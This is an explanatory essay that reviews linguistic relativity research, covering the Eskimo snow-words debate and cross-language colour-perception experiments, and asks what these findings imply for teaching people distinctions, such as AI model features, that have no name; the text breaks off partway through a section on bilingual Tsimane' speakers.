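# What linguistic relativity research implies about teaching people concepts they have no words for

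## What it means to lack a word for a concept

Linguistic relativity is the claim that the language people speak influences how they perceive, remember or reason. The idea goes back to German philosophers of the late eighteenth century, and psychologists have tested it since the 1950s, most often with colour words. A computer system that has learned from examples may sort cases, such as medical scans, by a difference people have no word for, and someone who works with the system may have to learn to see that difference. Research on linguistic relativity bears on how readily people can do this, what training they need, and whether coining a word helps.

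An AI model may respond to a property that no language has a word for. A model feature is a pattern in the model's internal activity that responds to some property of the input. Researchers can extract features and look at the inputs that activate them, but nothing in the model's training ensures that each feature matches a human word. An overseer, a person who must judge what an AI model is doing and decide whether to accept it, may therefore have to reason about a property without a word for it.

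A distinction is a difference someone can use to sort things into two groups, whether or not the difference has a name. A label is a word or other name for a category.

### Determinism and relativity

The modern debate starts from the American anthropological linguist Edward Sapir and his student Benjamin Lee Whorf. In *The Status of Linguistics as a Science*, Sapir (1929) wrote that human beings are "very much at the mercy of the particular language" of their society. He thought this held even for simple perception, so that someone who looks at a dozen lines sees them as straight, crooked, curved or zigzag because the words suggest those groups. In *Science and Linguistics*, Whorf (1940) went further, claiming that we "dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages." In his account, experience reaches us as a flux of impressions, and speakers organise it under an unstated agreement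 that is built into their grammar and that nobody can opt out of.

In their strongest reading, these passages amount to linguistic determinism, the claim that people cannot think or perceive what their language has no means to express. Whorf's own essay is hard to reconcile with that reading. His principle of relativity holds that people who face the same physical evidence will picture the world differently unless their languages are similar or "can in some way be calibrated". He also granted that Chinese and Turkish scientists had adopted the Western scientific picture in full, which they could hardly have done if their native languages had kept them from understanding its concepts. And he explained in English, without apparent difficulty, a Hopi noun that covers insects, aeroplanes, aviators and everything else that flies except birds.

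The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism* entry describes relativity as the weaker claim that a language can affect some of its speakers' cognition without making any thought unthinkable for them. Greek speakers, who must use different words for light and dark blue, categorise the two faster than English speakers do, but English speakers can still see the difference.

The weaker claim can become a truism, since nobody doubts that language affects thought somehow. The same entry therefore calls for two claims that researchers can test separately. The linguistic claim is that a feature is obligatory in one language and optional in another. The psychological claim is that speaking the language with the obligatory feature goes with a particular effect on cognition. An older entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Linguistic Relativity Hypothesis*, criticizes many writers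 for supplying only the linguistic claim and assuming the difference in thought. Whorf's 1940 essay is open to this criticism. He called Hopi a timeless language based on its grammar and vocabulary, without testing what Hopi speakers perceived or remembered. Later work by the linguist Ekkehart Malotki and others suggests that his more dramatic claims were false.

### Detecting, sorting, remembering, talking

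A person may be able to detect a difference without sorting things by it, or sort by it without being able to say anything about it. A missing word need not affect all of these abilities equally, although popular accounts treat it as a single deficit.

Detection depends least on words. Researchers usually measure it by the discrimination threshold, the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person can reliably detect. Briscoe, in *Color Categorization and Categorical Perception*, puts the number of shades that people with normal colour vision can tell apart at about 2 million, while English has eleven basic colour terms. Almost none of those shades has its own name, so the strict determinist view that language fixes what people can perceive fails even within English.

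Sorting requires more than detecting differences, because the sorter must treat things that look different as alike in some respect. People can have trouble sorting even when they can still detect differences. *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming* describes patients with semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of meanings, who could still tell similar colours apart but had trouble grouping them. Whether sorting also requires names is harder to determine, and much of the evidence comes from people who have lost words through illness or injury.

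*Color Categorization Independent of Color Naming* (Siuda-Krzywicka, Witzel and colleagues, 2019) describes one such man, RDS. After a stroke he could still name black, white and grey fairly well, but he named only 34% of the other colour patches correctly, while comparable healthy people named 93%. He often had to reason his way to a name, for example by recognising a patch as the colour of blood and concluding that it must be red. In another test, he saw pairs of two-coloured discs and had to pick the disc whose colours belonged to the same category, such as two shades of blue. He was right 80% of the time and the comparison group 90%. When he instead heard a colour name and had to choose the matching disc from the same displays, he scored 76% and the comparison group 99%.

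His two scores are close together, and guessing would have earned him 50% on either task, so the case for separate abilities depends mainly on how far he scored below healthy people on each. Further evidence is that his success with a given display when he heard a name did not predict his success when he sorted it.

Roberson and colleagues concluded that another patient, LEW, had intact colour categories but could no longer make deliberate use of them, although his sorting at first seems to suggest otherwise. Roberson, Davidoff and Braisby (1999), in *Similarity and categorisation*, found that he was severely impaired at sorting colours freely into groups. According to Roberson and Davidoff, in *Language Loss and the Categorical Judgments of Colour*, he took a patch at random, found its nearest match, then the nearest match to that one, and carried on until he had crossed from one colour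 category into the next. Yet when he had to pick the odd one out, he chose by category rather than by perceptual distance, and in a memory test he did worse with colours from the same category than with colours from different ones.

In *Language impairment and colour categories*, Davidoff and Luzzatti (2005) drew a much stronger conclusion from such patients, that colour categorisation is "logically impossible without labels". RDS's results are hard to reconcile with this claim. The two men's results may differ largely because their tasks did. RDS compared two discs at a time, while LEW had to apply one criterion across many patches without a word to help him keep to it.

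Benn, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, asked people with severe naming loss to pick out everyday objects that share a single feature, such as yellow things, or many features, such as animals. Three of the five had particular difficulty with the single-feature groups and two did not. In healthy adults, brain scans during both tasks showed little activity in language regions and more in regions that support demanding mental work of all kinds. Benn and colleagues suspect that damage to the latter regions, which lie beside the language areas, explains the difficulty better than the loss of words does. However, all these people, including RDS, were sorting things into categories they already knew. RDS had used colour words for most of his life before his stroke. Their cases therefore don't show whether someone can learn a new category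 without a word for it.

Memory relies more on words. Someone who sees a shade and must pick it out later can remember its name in the meantime. This depends on nameability, which is how easily and consistently speakers of a language can name a feature. In *The Whorfian Brain*, Athanasopoulos and Casaponsa use the older term codability and trace the link between naming and colour memory to experiments in the 1950s. Because a word can improve memory without changing how anything looks, tests in which people compare a colour with a remembered one are weak evidence about perception.

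Whorf imagined a scientist talking about the velocity of a chemical reaction to people who described all change in terms of intensity. They would take "velocity" to be his word for intensity, he would take "intensity" to be their word for velocity, and at first everyone would agree. Once the mismatch became clear, the scientist might try to explain velocity by comparing a good horse with a lazy one, but the others would answer that horses differ in intensity too. This invented example doesn't show how long the confusion would last, but it illustrates a hazard for any teacher. A learner can accept a new word and use it without complaint while attaching it to a concept they already had.

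Applying an old word to a new situation can mislead people. In *The Relation of Habitual Thought and Behavior to Language*, Whorf (1941) recalled from his insurance work that people who were very careful around full gasoline drums would smoke near "empty" ones, which held explosive vapour and were perhaps more dangerous. He chose this example himself and could not observe how the same people would have treated the drums under another name, so it illustrates his claim but does not test it.

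### Three shades and a word boundary

Three shades, A, B and C, can illustrate what each theory predicts. They run from green towards blue in equal steps. One language has one word for A and B and a different word for C. Another language has a single word for all three.

Categorical perception means telling two things apart more easily when they belong to different categories than when they belong to the same one, even though the physical difference is equal. Here, it would mean that people tell B from C faster or more accurately than they tell A from B.

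| Theory | Speakers with a word boundary between B and C | Speakers with one word for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Words only report what people already see | A–B and B–C equally easy | A–B and B–C equally easy |
| Linguistic relativity | B–C easier than A–B | A–B and B–C equally easy |
| Linguistic determinism, strictly read | B–C possible to tell apart, A–B impossible | Neither pair possible to tell apart |

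A determinist could instead hold the milder view that everyone sees the differences but only speakers of the first language can form a category that includes A and B and excludes C.

An advantage for B–C supports relativity only if it differs between the two groups of speakers, because human vision might divide the shades at that point for everyone. Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues cite evidence that infants process colours categorically before they acquire language. Willett Kempton (1994) explains in *Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis color test* that, in the experiment he ran with the anthropologist Paul Kay, A and B were slightly further apart than B and C, so a speaker who chose C as the most different was following the word boundary rather than the visual distance.

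If the advantage is real and comes from language, years of calling B and C by different names may have permanently increased the perceived difference between them. Alternatively, as Lupyan (2012) proposes in *Linguistically Modulated Perception and Cognition*, the names may come to mind when people look at the shades and make them seem more different only while the names are active. This second account fits repeated findings that such effects can disappear. Kay and Kempton (1984), in *What Is the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, eliminated their own colour effect in a second experiment designed to block the mechanism they suspected, and Lupyan reviews studies in which differences between speakers vanished when people had to do a verbal task at the same time.

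The psychologist Lila Gleitman counts such results against Whorf because, in her view, if the effect disappears when the words are unavailable, perception itself never changed. Lupyan replies that language is normally active while people look at things, so its momentary influence is part of how they perceive. This matters for teaching because a lasting change in perception should let the learner see the distinction without the word, while a momentary one would require the word to be active each time.

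### Whether concepts or words come first

These predictions reflect an older disagreement about what happens when someone learns a word. In *Does vocabulary help structure the mind?*, Lupyan and Zettersten use the term cognitive priority for the view that the learner already has the concept and attaches a sound to it. They quote Gleitman and the psychologist Cynthia Fisher, who hold that meanings "arise independently of exposure to any language". They also quote the linguist Geoffrey Pullum, who ridiculed the claim that Eskimo languages are remarkable for their many snow words. He added that the claim would be dull even if it were true, because specialists of every sort have words for what they deal with, as horse breeders do for breeds and botanists do for leaf shapes. Lupyan and Zettersten defend linguistic priority, the view that experience with words helps to form the concepts.

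Critics of the view that words label concepts people already have raise two difficulties. First, languages divide up even universal experiences, such as eating and carrying, in different ways, which would be odd if every vocabulary labeled the same set of concepts. Second, the concepts would have to come from somewhere other than words. Nature might supply *dog*, but the boundaries of *tree* are less clear, and the US National Park Service uses a general rule of more than 20 feet in height and a trunk over two inches thick. For *meanwhile* or *pathetic*, it is hard to say what concept a child would have before hearing the word.

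The standard reply is that whoever coined each of these words presumably had something in mind. Lupyan and Zettersten concede that learners need some prior sense of space to acquire *somewhere* and of time to acquire *meanwhile*. They borrow an example from William James, the nineteenth-century psychologist, who thought that the names "claret" and "burgundy" help a drinker tell the two flavours apart, but did not think they would do much for a drinker who could taste no difference to begin with.

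Even defenders of linguistic priority accept that people can learn a distinction their language does not name. Lupyan and Zettersten say that nothing prevents this, but that a word guarantees every speaker learns the distinction, since nobody can use the word properly otherwise. How one would teach such a distinction depends on whether concepts come before words. If they do, the teacher should concentrate on choosing cases, and can introduce the word when people need to discuss what they have learned to see. If words help to build concepts, the label should be part of the training from the start. Pullum's breeders and botanists do not settle this question for distinctions that a machine has found, because they could learn theirs from colleagues who already saw them.

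## Counting words for snow

Pullum's remark about horse breeders comes from his attack on the best-known example, the claim that Eskimos have dozens or even hundreds of words for snow. People who repeat it often treat three claims as one: that the number of words is huge, that Inuit languages give snow unusual weight compared with other languages, and that Inuit people therefore see snow differently. Only the third is about thought, and counting words can't test it.

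In older literature, "Eskimo" refers to the Inuit and Yupik peoples, who live from Siberia to Greenland, and to their languages. Some people consider the term derogatory.

### From four words to four hundred

The anthropologist Franz Boas gave the original examples in 1911, in the introduction to a handbook of American Indian languages. He listed *aput* for snow on the ground, *qana* for falling snow, *piqsirpoq* for drifting snow and *qimuqsuq* for a snowdrift. He used them to show that languages group ideas differently. English has unrelated words for lakes, rivers, rain and dew, which another language might derive from a single word for water. Kaplan (2003) points out in *Inuit Snow Terms* that the snow words weren't in the introduction's section on how environment influences language.

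Whorf's 1940 essay turned the example into a claim about thought. He wrote that an Eskimo would find a single word for all snow "almost unthinkable", named five kinds of snow and added that there were others. He cited no source and gave no Inuit words. By Pullum's (1991) count in *The great Eskimo vocabulary hoax*, Boas's four terms had grown to at least seven. Whorf was also wrong about English, which has "slush" for partly melted snow and "blizzard" for a heavy snowstorm.

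Later writers made numbers up. A 1978 play mentions fifty words for snow. In 1984 a trivia encyclopedia gave nine, a *New York Times* editorial one hundred and a Cleveland television forecast two hundred. Four years later, the *Times* printed "about four dozen" for snow and ice together. The figure of four hundred came from a writer who admitted to a magazine's fact-checker that it had no source.

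Laura Martin, an anthropologist at Cleveland State University, traced this history in a 1982 conference paper and published a shortened version in 1986. She found that authors had copied the example from one another without consulting linguists, Inuit people or the published dictionaries. They also wrote as though there were a single Eskimo language. Martin herself relied on a dictionary of West Greenlandic, where she found two roots for snow itself, *qanik* for snow in the air and *aput* for snow on the ground. She concluded that these languages distinguish about as much as English does with "snow" and "flake".

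Kaplan, a specialist in these languages, accepts Martin's history but not her count. The other languages have a third root, *aniu*, for fallen snow, which West Greenlandic lacks. He also objects that "flake" isn't really a snow word, since paint and dandruff come in flakes too. So by Martin's standard, English has one basic snow word and most Eskimo languages have three.

Pullum made Martin's findings widely known with a humorous essay in 1989. In the 1991 version he says flatly that Eskimos "do not have lots of different words for snow". More than twenty years later, in Language Log's *Bad science reporting again*, he wrote that he had never meant to establish a negative claim about the vocabulary's size, but the sentence in his essay is hard to read as anything else. His main complaint, that almost nobody had checked, doesn't depend on that claim.

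### Why there is no single number

Speakers of Inuit and Yupik languages build long words by adding suffixes to a root. According to *The use of complex structures with a word class change in Inuktitut*, words in Inuktitut, a Canadian Inuit language, average 3.72 meaningful parts, compared with 1.68 in English. A single Inuktitut word can mean "But also, because I never went to the really big house", and nobody would list it as a word for a house. Speakers can form new words about snow just as freely, so counting them would be like counting English sentences about snow.

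Linguists count lexemes, which are roughly dictionary entries, so "speak", "speaks" and "spoke" count as one. Woodbury (1991), in *Counting Eskimo words for snow*, listed the lexemes for snow and related things in a dictionary of Central Alaskan Yupik. He arranged them under fifteen meanings and left the counting to the reader. The total depends on whether the reader includes words for frost and for clinging debris that may be snow, lint or dirt. It also depends on whether they count synonyms separately, count nouns and verbs with the same basic sense separately, and include words that occur in only one dialect.

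Word origins also complicate the count. *Igluksaq* appeared on one list as "snow for igloo making", but its parts mean "house" and "material for", so it probably covers plywood and nails as well. *Mapsa*, an Alaskan word for an overhanging ledge of snow, originally meant "spleen", an organ that overhangs others. A strict count would leave out *igluksaq*, but *mapsa* is harder to decide because speakers do use it for a kind of snow.

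The answer depends mostly on what one decides to count:

| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Roots for snow itself in West Greenlandic (Martin) | 2 |
| Roots for snow itself in most Eskimo languages (Kaplan) | 3 |
| Snow-related meanings in Central Alaskan Yupik (Woodbury) | 15 |
| Separate entries under those fifteen meanings | 33 |
| All inflected forms of just four snow nouns (Pullum) | more than 1,000 |

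None of these results is wrong, but most can't be compared with English unless someone counts English words in the same way. Woodbury's list of English snow terms has more than twenty entries, including "avalanche", "flurry", "powder" and "hardpack". He told Pullum that he would accept about a dozen Yupik words, or a couple of dozen on a liberal count. Pullum considered that total not remarkably different from the English one.

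The claim that these languages have hundreds of separate snow words thus has no support. Kaplan still thinks snow is unusually prominent in their vocabularies. After excluding the doubtful cases, he finds an extensive vocabulary for snow and ice in Inupiaq, the Inuit language of northern Alaska. He would expect this, since misjudging the surface underfoot can have serious consequences for a traveller or hunter.

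### Climate and the need for words

Boas suggested that the way a language groups ideas must depend partly on the "chief interests of a people". In *Languages Support Efficient Communication about the Environment*, Regier, Carstensen and Kemp turned this into a testable causal chain, in which the local environment affects what people need to talk about, and that need affects how finely their vocabulary divides things up. Separate words for different kinds of snow make speech more precise, but learning and remembering them is worth the effort only if speakers use them often.

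Few languages are spoken near the poles, so Regier and colleagues tested the idea by looking at languages that use the same word for snow and ice. Whorf had noted that Aztec uses one form for snow, ice and cold. If need shapes vocabulary, such languages should occur mainly in warm places. Regier and colleagues checked reference works for 50 languages from many families and found 13 that used the same form for snow and ice. In a larger collection of online word lists, 21 languages did so and 145 did not. They left out languages that lacked either word, because it is no surprise that people who never encounter snow have no word for it.

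The prediction held in both sets of languages. For the set of 50, the statistical model gives a 9% chance that a language uses one word for both snow and ice at 8.7°C, the average temperature where English originated, and a 31% chance at 21.8°C, the average for Aztec. In the larger set, the chances are 3% and 26%. Many languages in warm regions still have separate words, sometimes because they borrowed one from a colonial language. A warm climate seems to weaken the pressure to distinguish snow from ice without forcing speakers to use the same word for both.

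Pullum doubted that people surrounded by snow would talk about it much. He compared it to sand on a beach, a background for which even beach bums have only one word. Regier and colleagues checked this with Twitter messages in 18 languages and found that speakers of languages from colder places mentioned snow and ice more often. So did English speakers in colder places when they compared 25 urban areas in the United States, and differences in grammar can't explain that result.

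The link with temperature could still have another cause, because societies near the equator tend to be less complex and their languages may have broader categories in general. To check, Regier and colleagues ran the same analysis on hundreds of other pairs of meanings that some languages express with one word. Only two pairs showed a statistically stronger link with warmth: air and wind, and man and male animal. Snow and ice are therefore unusual, as the theory predicts. But it is hard to see why a warm climate would lead people to use one word for a man and a male animal, so a strong correlation doesn't show what causes it.

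### Dictionaries of 616 languages

Khishigsuren, Regier and colleagues (2025), in *A computational analysis of lexical elaboration across languages*, measured how much weight many concepts have in different languages. They assembled 1,574 bilingual dictionaries between English and 616 other languages. Copyright kept them from reading many of the dictionaries in full, but they could get counts of each English word. Their score for snow is based on the share of a dictionary's words that are the English word "snow". If "snow" appeared 50 times in a dictionary of 100,000 words, its share would be 0.05%.

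Eastern Canadian Inuktitut had the highest score for snow of all 616 languages in *Do Inuit languages really have many words for snow?* (Kemp, Vylomova and colleagues, 2025). The other two Inuit languages in the collection also scored high, and the top twenty included Central Alaskan Yupik, Japanese and Scots. The Inuktitut dictionary has *kikalukpok*, "noisy walking on hard snow", and Scots has *feughter*, a sudden, slight fall of snow. The method also confirmed 147 of 163 claims that earlier scholars had made about particular languages and concepts, which suggests that its scores usually reflect real features of the languages.

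Using shares avoids having to decide what counts as a word, but it makes the result depend on how the dictionary was written. The score for snow would rise if an entry translated *igluksaq* as "snow for igloo making", or if an example sentence under an unrelated word mentioned snow. Kemp, the senior author, told Grammar Girl's *How can there be hundreds of words for snow?* that the team could not confirm an earlier claim about Hindi words for doctors, perhaps because doctors appear in so many example sentences. Some of the dictionaries are also centuries old and may reflect what missionaries and traders wanted to discuss. And because the method relies on English translations, it leaves out any concept that English has no single word for.

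Even if the ranking is right, it doesn't support the popular numbers or Whorf's claim about thought. A large share of a dictionary is not a count of words for snow, and *kikalukpok* refers to a way of walking rather than a kind of snow. Victor Mair, a specialist in Chinese, argues in Language Log's *Sapir-Whorf redux* that the study reopens the door to linguistic relativity by "a slight crack". But the team didn't test anyone's perception or memory, and their explanation is that people's circumstances shape their vocabulary, not that vocabulary shapes thought.

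In Scientific American's *Linguists Find Proof of Sweeping Language Pattern Once Deemed a ‘Hoax’*, the linguist Lynne Murphy gives a simpler explanation, that single words take less effort than phrases, so people tend to have them for things they mention often. Marshallese, a Pacific language, has the word *jatbo* for the smell of damp clothing. English speakers can express the same idea in four words, and Murphy does not think *jatbo* reveals any special ability to process smells.

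### What a missing word implies about ability

The results for rain suggest that need matters more than exposure. Kemp expected languages from the rainiest places to have the largest rain vocabularies, but several of the highest-scoring languages come from southern Africa, where rainfall is moderate. He suggests that people whose survival depends on uncertain rain talk about it even when there is none, whereas people have no need to talk about snow when it is absent. He proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

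In *Usage frequency predicts lexicalization across languages*, Khishigsuren, Mollica and colleagues looked more broadly, at over a thousand concepts. They found that the concepts people mention often in dozens of languages are also the ones most languages have a word for. Causation could run partly the other way, since people may mention a thing more readily when they have a short name for it.

If people coin words mainly for what they need to discuss, a missing word is weak evidence that they can't draw the distinction. They may see it but have had no reason to talk about it, or they may use a phrase instead. Pullum makes this point in *Arctic Slush* (The Chronicle of Higher Education, 2011), observing that English has no single word for the "spreading of ignorant twaddle by lazy journalists", although readers have no trouble forming the concept.

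Specialists can quickly develop the words they need. Skiers distinguish powder, crust and slush because the differences matter to them, even though they speak English, which Whorf thought had only one word for snow. Specialists also know more of the words within Inupiaq. According to Kaplan, many of its snow and ice terms are unknown to much of the Inupiaq-speaking population. *Piqaluyak*, glacial ice from a river, is likely to be familiar only to elders and particularly hunters. They share a native language with their neighbours, so the difference in vocabulary can't come from the language and probably comes from their work and experience.

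A hunter may well judge snow better than a neighbour who lacks the terms, but the hunter has also spent years travelling on it. When a learner has no word for a distinction, a teacher therefore knows little about whether the learner can see it. The learner may never have needed to look for it, in which case practice with examples is the first thing to try. A missing word does become a problem when several people must discuss what they see, and the skiers solved this by coining one.

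## Comparing speakers with different colour words

To test whether vocabulary affects perception, researchers have given speakers of different languages the same tasks, most often with colours. They check whether people perform better at the boundaries their own language marks. Several famous experiments found this advantage, but attempts to replicate it have often failed.

### Berlin and Kay, the Dani and the Berinmo

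In 1969 the anthropologists Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared colour terms in 20 languages. They concluded that languages draw on a common set of up to 11 basic categories and add them in a partly fixed order. In *Concepts Are Restructured During Language Contact*, Malik-Moraleda, Mahowald and colleagues (2023) point out that the speakers were all bilingual and that most lived in the United States and spoke English, so contact with English may have made their colour terms more alike. When Kay and others later surveyed monolingual speakers, they found more variation.

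If everyone shares the same colour categories, people should remember the best examples of each well even without names for them. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider tested this in the early 1970s with the Dani of highland New Guinea, whose language has two basic colour terms, roughly one for dark and cool colours and one for light and warm ones. She showed people a coloured chip, took it away and asked them to pick it out of a large array of chips. The Dani remembered fewer chips than Americans did, but both groups did best with focal colours, the shades that speakers of many languages choose as the best examples of terms such as "red" and "green".

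Heider also taught Dani volunteers new colour names. They made fewer errors with names for focal colours than for in-between shades, and in a later experiment they learned a category faster when a focal colour was at its centre. The Dani could evidently learn names for distinctions that had no name in their language, and human vision seemed to make some of these easier to learn than others.

Debi Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff reported different results in 2000 for speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with five basic colour terms. Berinmo speakers remembered focal colours no better than other colours once the researchers corrected for people's tendency to choose certain chips whether or not those chips were right. They also learned names for focal colours no more easily.

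Berinmo speakers use *nol* for most greens and blues and *wor* for yellows, oranges and browns. In one task, people saw a shade briefly and then picked it out from a pair. According to *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, English speakers did better when the pair straddled the boundary between green and blue. Berinmo speakers did better when it straddled a boundary between Berinmo colour words, but not when it straddled an English one. They also found it no easier to learn to separate green from blue than to learn an arbitrary division within green.

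A distinction that seems obvious to a teacher may therefore give no advantage to a learner whose language has no separate words for it. The memory results are harder to interpret, because people may have remembered the name of the first shade rather than the shade itself.

### Russian blues

In a 2007 study, Jonathan Winawer and colleagues reduced the role of memory by keeping all the colours on the screen. Russian speakers use *goluboj* for lighter blues and *sinij* for darker ones, and have no everyday word that covers both. On each trial, people saw one blue square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the two matched it. They also sorted 20 blues into lighter and darker so that the researchers could find where each person put the boundary between them.

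Russian speakers found the match faster when the wrong answer lay on the other side of their boundary between light and dark blue. English speakers drew that boundary in almost the same place but had no such advantage. The Russian speakers' advantage appeared only when the two colours were close together, and it disappeared when they silently rehearsed a string of digits. *Language and Color Perception* notes that a spatial task did not disrupt it. This suggests that the names influence perception only while they are active. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* explains that a verbal task should not undo a permanent change.

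Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, looked for the advantage again and did not find it. They first compared 17 Russian speakers with 18 English-speaking controls at the University of Aberdeen, using 15 of the original 20 blues and giving people 40 trials with each pair instead of four. Crossing the boundary made no reliable difference in either group, or in a second experiment with 20 people in Moscow who spoke only Russian or had learned English late.

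The original advantage may have come from lightness. In Aberdeen, people took longer over pairs of dark blues, which would raise the average response time for pairs within a category. Winawer's Russian speakers were also slower overall than his English speakers (about 1,085 milliseconds against 938), and differences between conditions tend to be larger in slow responders. A general difficulty with dark blues could have looked like an advantage at the boundary, mainly among the Russian speakers. This doesn't easily explain why the digits and the spatial task had different effects, and Martinovic and colleagues did not repeat those conditions.

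The study has other limits. The screen could not produce the darkest blue or the four lightest ones. Most of the Russian speakers in Aberdeen came from the Baltic states and had learned a second language early, and only 11 of the 18 controls had English as their first language. When the researchers applied a single boundary to everyone and kept the slowest responses, they did find faster responses at the boundary, both among the Russian speakers and in the whole sample. But they tried this analysis only after seeing the main result.

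The Russian words did seem to matter when people sorted single squares. Russian speakers switched from one category to the other over a narrower range of shades than the controls did, which suggests a clearer division. But people in Moscow moved the boundary between the two blues when the researchers showed them more light shades or more dark ones, though they did not move the boundary between light blue and green. Having two basic words seems to help people sort consistently, but there is little sign here that it helps them tell the shades apart faster.

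### Left and right visual fields

In 2006 Aubrey Gilbert and colleagues tried to detect the influence of words without comparing languages. What a person sees to the right of the point they are looking at goes first to the left half of the brain, which processes most language in most people. Any effect of words should therefore be stronger for things seen on the right.

The participants looked at the centre of a ring of 12 green or blue squares. Eleven were the same colour, and participants had to say whether the odd one was on the left or the right. They responded faster when the odd square was green among blues or blue among greens, but only when it was on the right, and this advantage disappeared when they had to do a verbal task at the same time. There were only 11 participants. Because they all spoke English, faster responses at the boundary between green and blue could have come from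 vision rather than words, so the evidence for an effect of language was the difference between the two sides and the effect of the verbal task.

*Colour Categorization and its Effect on Perception* (Štěpánková and Urbánek, 2021) reports a version of the experiment with 106 Czech students, using blues and purples. The students responded faster when the odd square was on the left, whether or not it came from the other category. Crossing the boundary between blue and purple gave no advantage specific to the right. Štěpánková and Urbánek suggest that the task depends heavily on attention, for which the right half of the brain is particularly important.

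The two experiments differed in method as well as size. Gilbert's team selected people who put the boundary between green and blue in the same place. The Czech team chose shades on which at least 94% of a separate group of 34 people had agreed, but did not check where each of its 106 participants put the boundary, so some may have seen all four shades as blue. One early follow-up to Gilbert's work found a stronger effect on the right and a weaker one on the left. But Martinovic and colleagues list four other studies that failed to reproduce the difference between the two sides, so that difference is weak evidence that words affect perception.

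### Brain responses to light and dark blue

A reaction time covers everything from seeing a colour to pressing a key. To look at an earlier stage, Guillaume Thierry and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the brains of Greek and English speakers. Greek speakers call light blue *ghalazio* and dark blue *ble*. Participants watched a stream of coloured circles and pressed a button when a square appeared, so they could ignore colour. Most of the circles were the same shade, but a few were lighter or darker.

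A rare stimulus of this kind typically produces a more negative brain signal than a repeated one, about a fifth of a second after it appears. Greek speakers showed a larger difference for blues than for greens, while English speakers did not. Many researchers treated this as the best evidence that words affect perception early and automatically.

In *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*, Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026) tested the claim in three experiments. The first used Thierry's colours with 27 Russian speakers, who also have two basic words for blue. Their responses to changes in blue were no larger than those to changes in green, and the data favoured no difference by about three to one. The responses depended instead on lightness, as a light circle after several dark ones produced the negative signal but a dark circle after several light ones did not.

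In the second experiment, 36 English speakers saw pairs of colours that have separate basic words in English (pink and red, or yellow and brown) and pairs that share one (light and dark blue, or light and dark green). The pairs with separate names did not produce a larger signal. However, participants often disagreed with the intended names, which weakens the test. Ten called the "red" sample pink and only eight called it red, while as many called the "brown" sample green as brown.

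The third experiment had no such problem. Its 25 participants saw red change to green and green to red, which are clearly different categories for English speakers. With lightness and saturation held equal, the change produced no reliable negative signal. The signal appeared when the colours also differed in how strongly their lightness contrasted with the background. Martinovic and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects adaptation, in which the brain responds less to a repeated level of contrast and so responds more strongly to a new one.

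If so, the signal is a poor measure of colour categories. But adaptation to contrast can't by itself explain the original difference between Greek and English speakers, because both groups saw the same colours. *Colour categories are reflected in sensory stages of colour perception* mentions a difference in attention between the two groups as one possible explanation. The original estimate was also so imprecise that it was compatible with a true effect close to zero. Researchers have since tried to reproduce the Greek result in a computer simulation. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* describes networks that learned Russian or English colour terms, but the researchers used Thierry's data to validate them. The simulation shows one way words could produce such an effect, but it isn't independent evidence that they do so in people.

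### When words make a difference

*Perceiving colour through a language lens* (Kapelle and Flecken, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language and colour perception published since 2000. Only 14 of the studies compared speakers of different languages. Kapelle and Flecken looked most closely at experiments that, like Winawer's, gave people a verbal task to keep them from using colour names.

Memory demands made a large difference. A verbal task fairly consistently reduced categorical perception, the advantage in telling apart colours from different categories, when people had to keep a colour in mind, but the results were mixed when they could see all the colours at once. This fits the idea that people use names to remember colours, and makes it less certain that names affect how colours look.

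Verbal tasks that required people to do something, such as read words aloud, reduced the advantage more often than tasks in which people only saw a word. So did tasks that lasted over several trials, such as remembering digits. But demanding tasks also take up attention and general memory, so Kapelle and Flecken warn that the loss of an advantage may have little to do with words.

Michael Pilling and colleagues found that a verbal task removed the category advantage when it came in predictable blocks, but not when they mixed it unpredictably with other trials. People who expect to be unable to use names may decide to rely on their eyes from the start. If so, the missing advantage reflects their choice of strategy and doesn't show that people need names to tell the colours apart.

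One recent result is even harder to fit with the simple account. Lithuanian has two basic words for blue and Norwegian has one. Speakers of both languages were faster at telling apart blues on opposite sides of the Lithuanian boundary when they did a verbal task in Lithuanian, but not when they did it in Norwegian. On the simple account, the Lithuanian task should have weakened the effect of the Lithuanian words, but it seems to have activated them.

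Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek (2026) propose reinterpreting relativity research using ad hoc cognition, the idea that people form concepts for the task at hand instead of retrieving fixed ones. It would then be normal for effects to appear in some tasks and not others. To be testable, though, such a theory must predict beforehand which tasks will produce them. Small samples make such predictions harder to check. Few of the papers in Kapelle and Flecken's review reported whether the study was large enough to detect the expected effect, and experiments that found no effect may not have been published.

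There is less evidence that words affect basic detection. Korean, unlike English, has separate basic words for two kinds of green, and *Language and Color Perception* describes work in which only Korean speakers showed categorical perception for such colours. Yet Korean and English speakers had the same discrimination thresholds. Learners with no word for a distinction are most likely to have trouble remembering examples and sorting them consistently. A teacher can reduce the memory problem by keeping examples side by side.

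### Learning colour words later

Russian and Greek speakers learn their words for blue as children. People who learn a second language with more colour words are more like someone learning an unfamiliar distinction later in life.

The Tsimane' are farmers and foragers in the Bolivian Amazon. Monolingual speakers of their language use two words, *shandyes* and *yụshñus*, more or less interchangeably for the whole range of greens and blues. Bolivian Spanish separates *verde* (green), *azul* (dark blue) and *celeste* (light blue). Malik-Moraleda and colleagues tested 71 Tsimane' monolinguals, 30 Tsimane'–Spanish bilinguals and 30 Spanish monolinguals. The bilinguals who gave details of their background had started learning Spanish at an average age of about 12. Everyone named 84 coloured chips one at a time and then pointed out all the chips that each colour word could describe. The bilinguals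 did both tasks in each language.

To compare the groups, the researchers calculated average surprisal, which measures how uncertain a listener remains about which chip a speaker means after hearing its name. For a chip *c*, the formula is:

S(c) = Σ P(w | c) × log₂ [1 / P(c | w)]

The sum runs over every word *w* that people use for chip *c*. P(w | c) is the probability that a speaker uses *w* for *c*, and P(c | w) is the probability that a speaker who uses *w* means *c*. The calculation treats all chips as equally likely before the listener hears the word.

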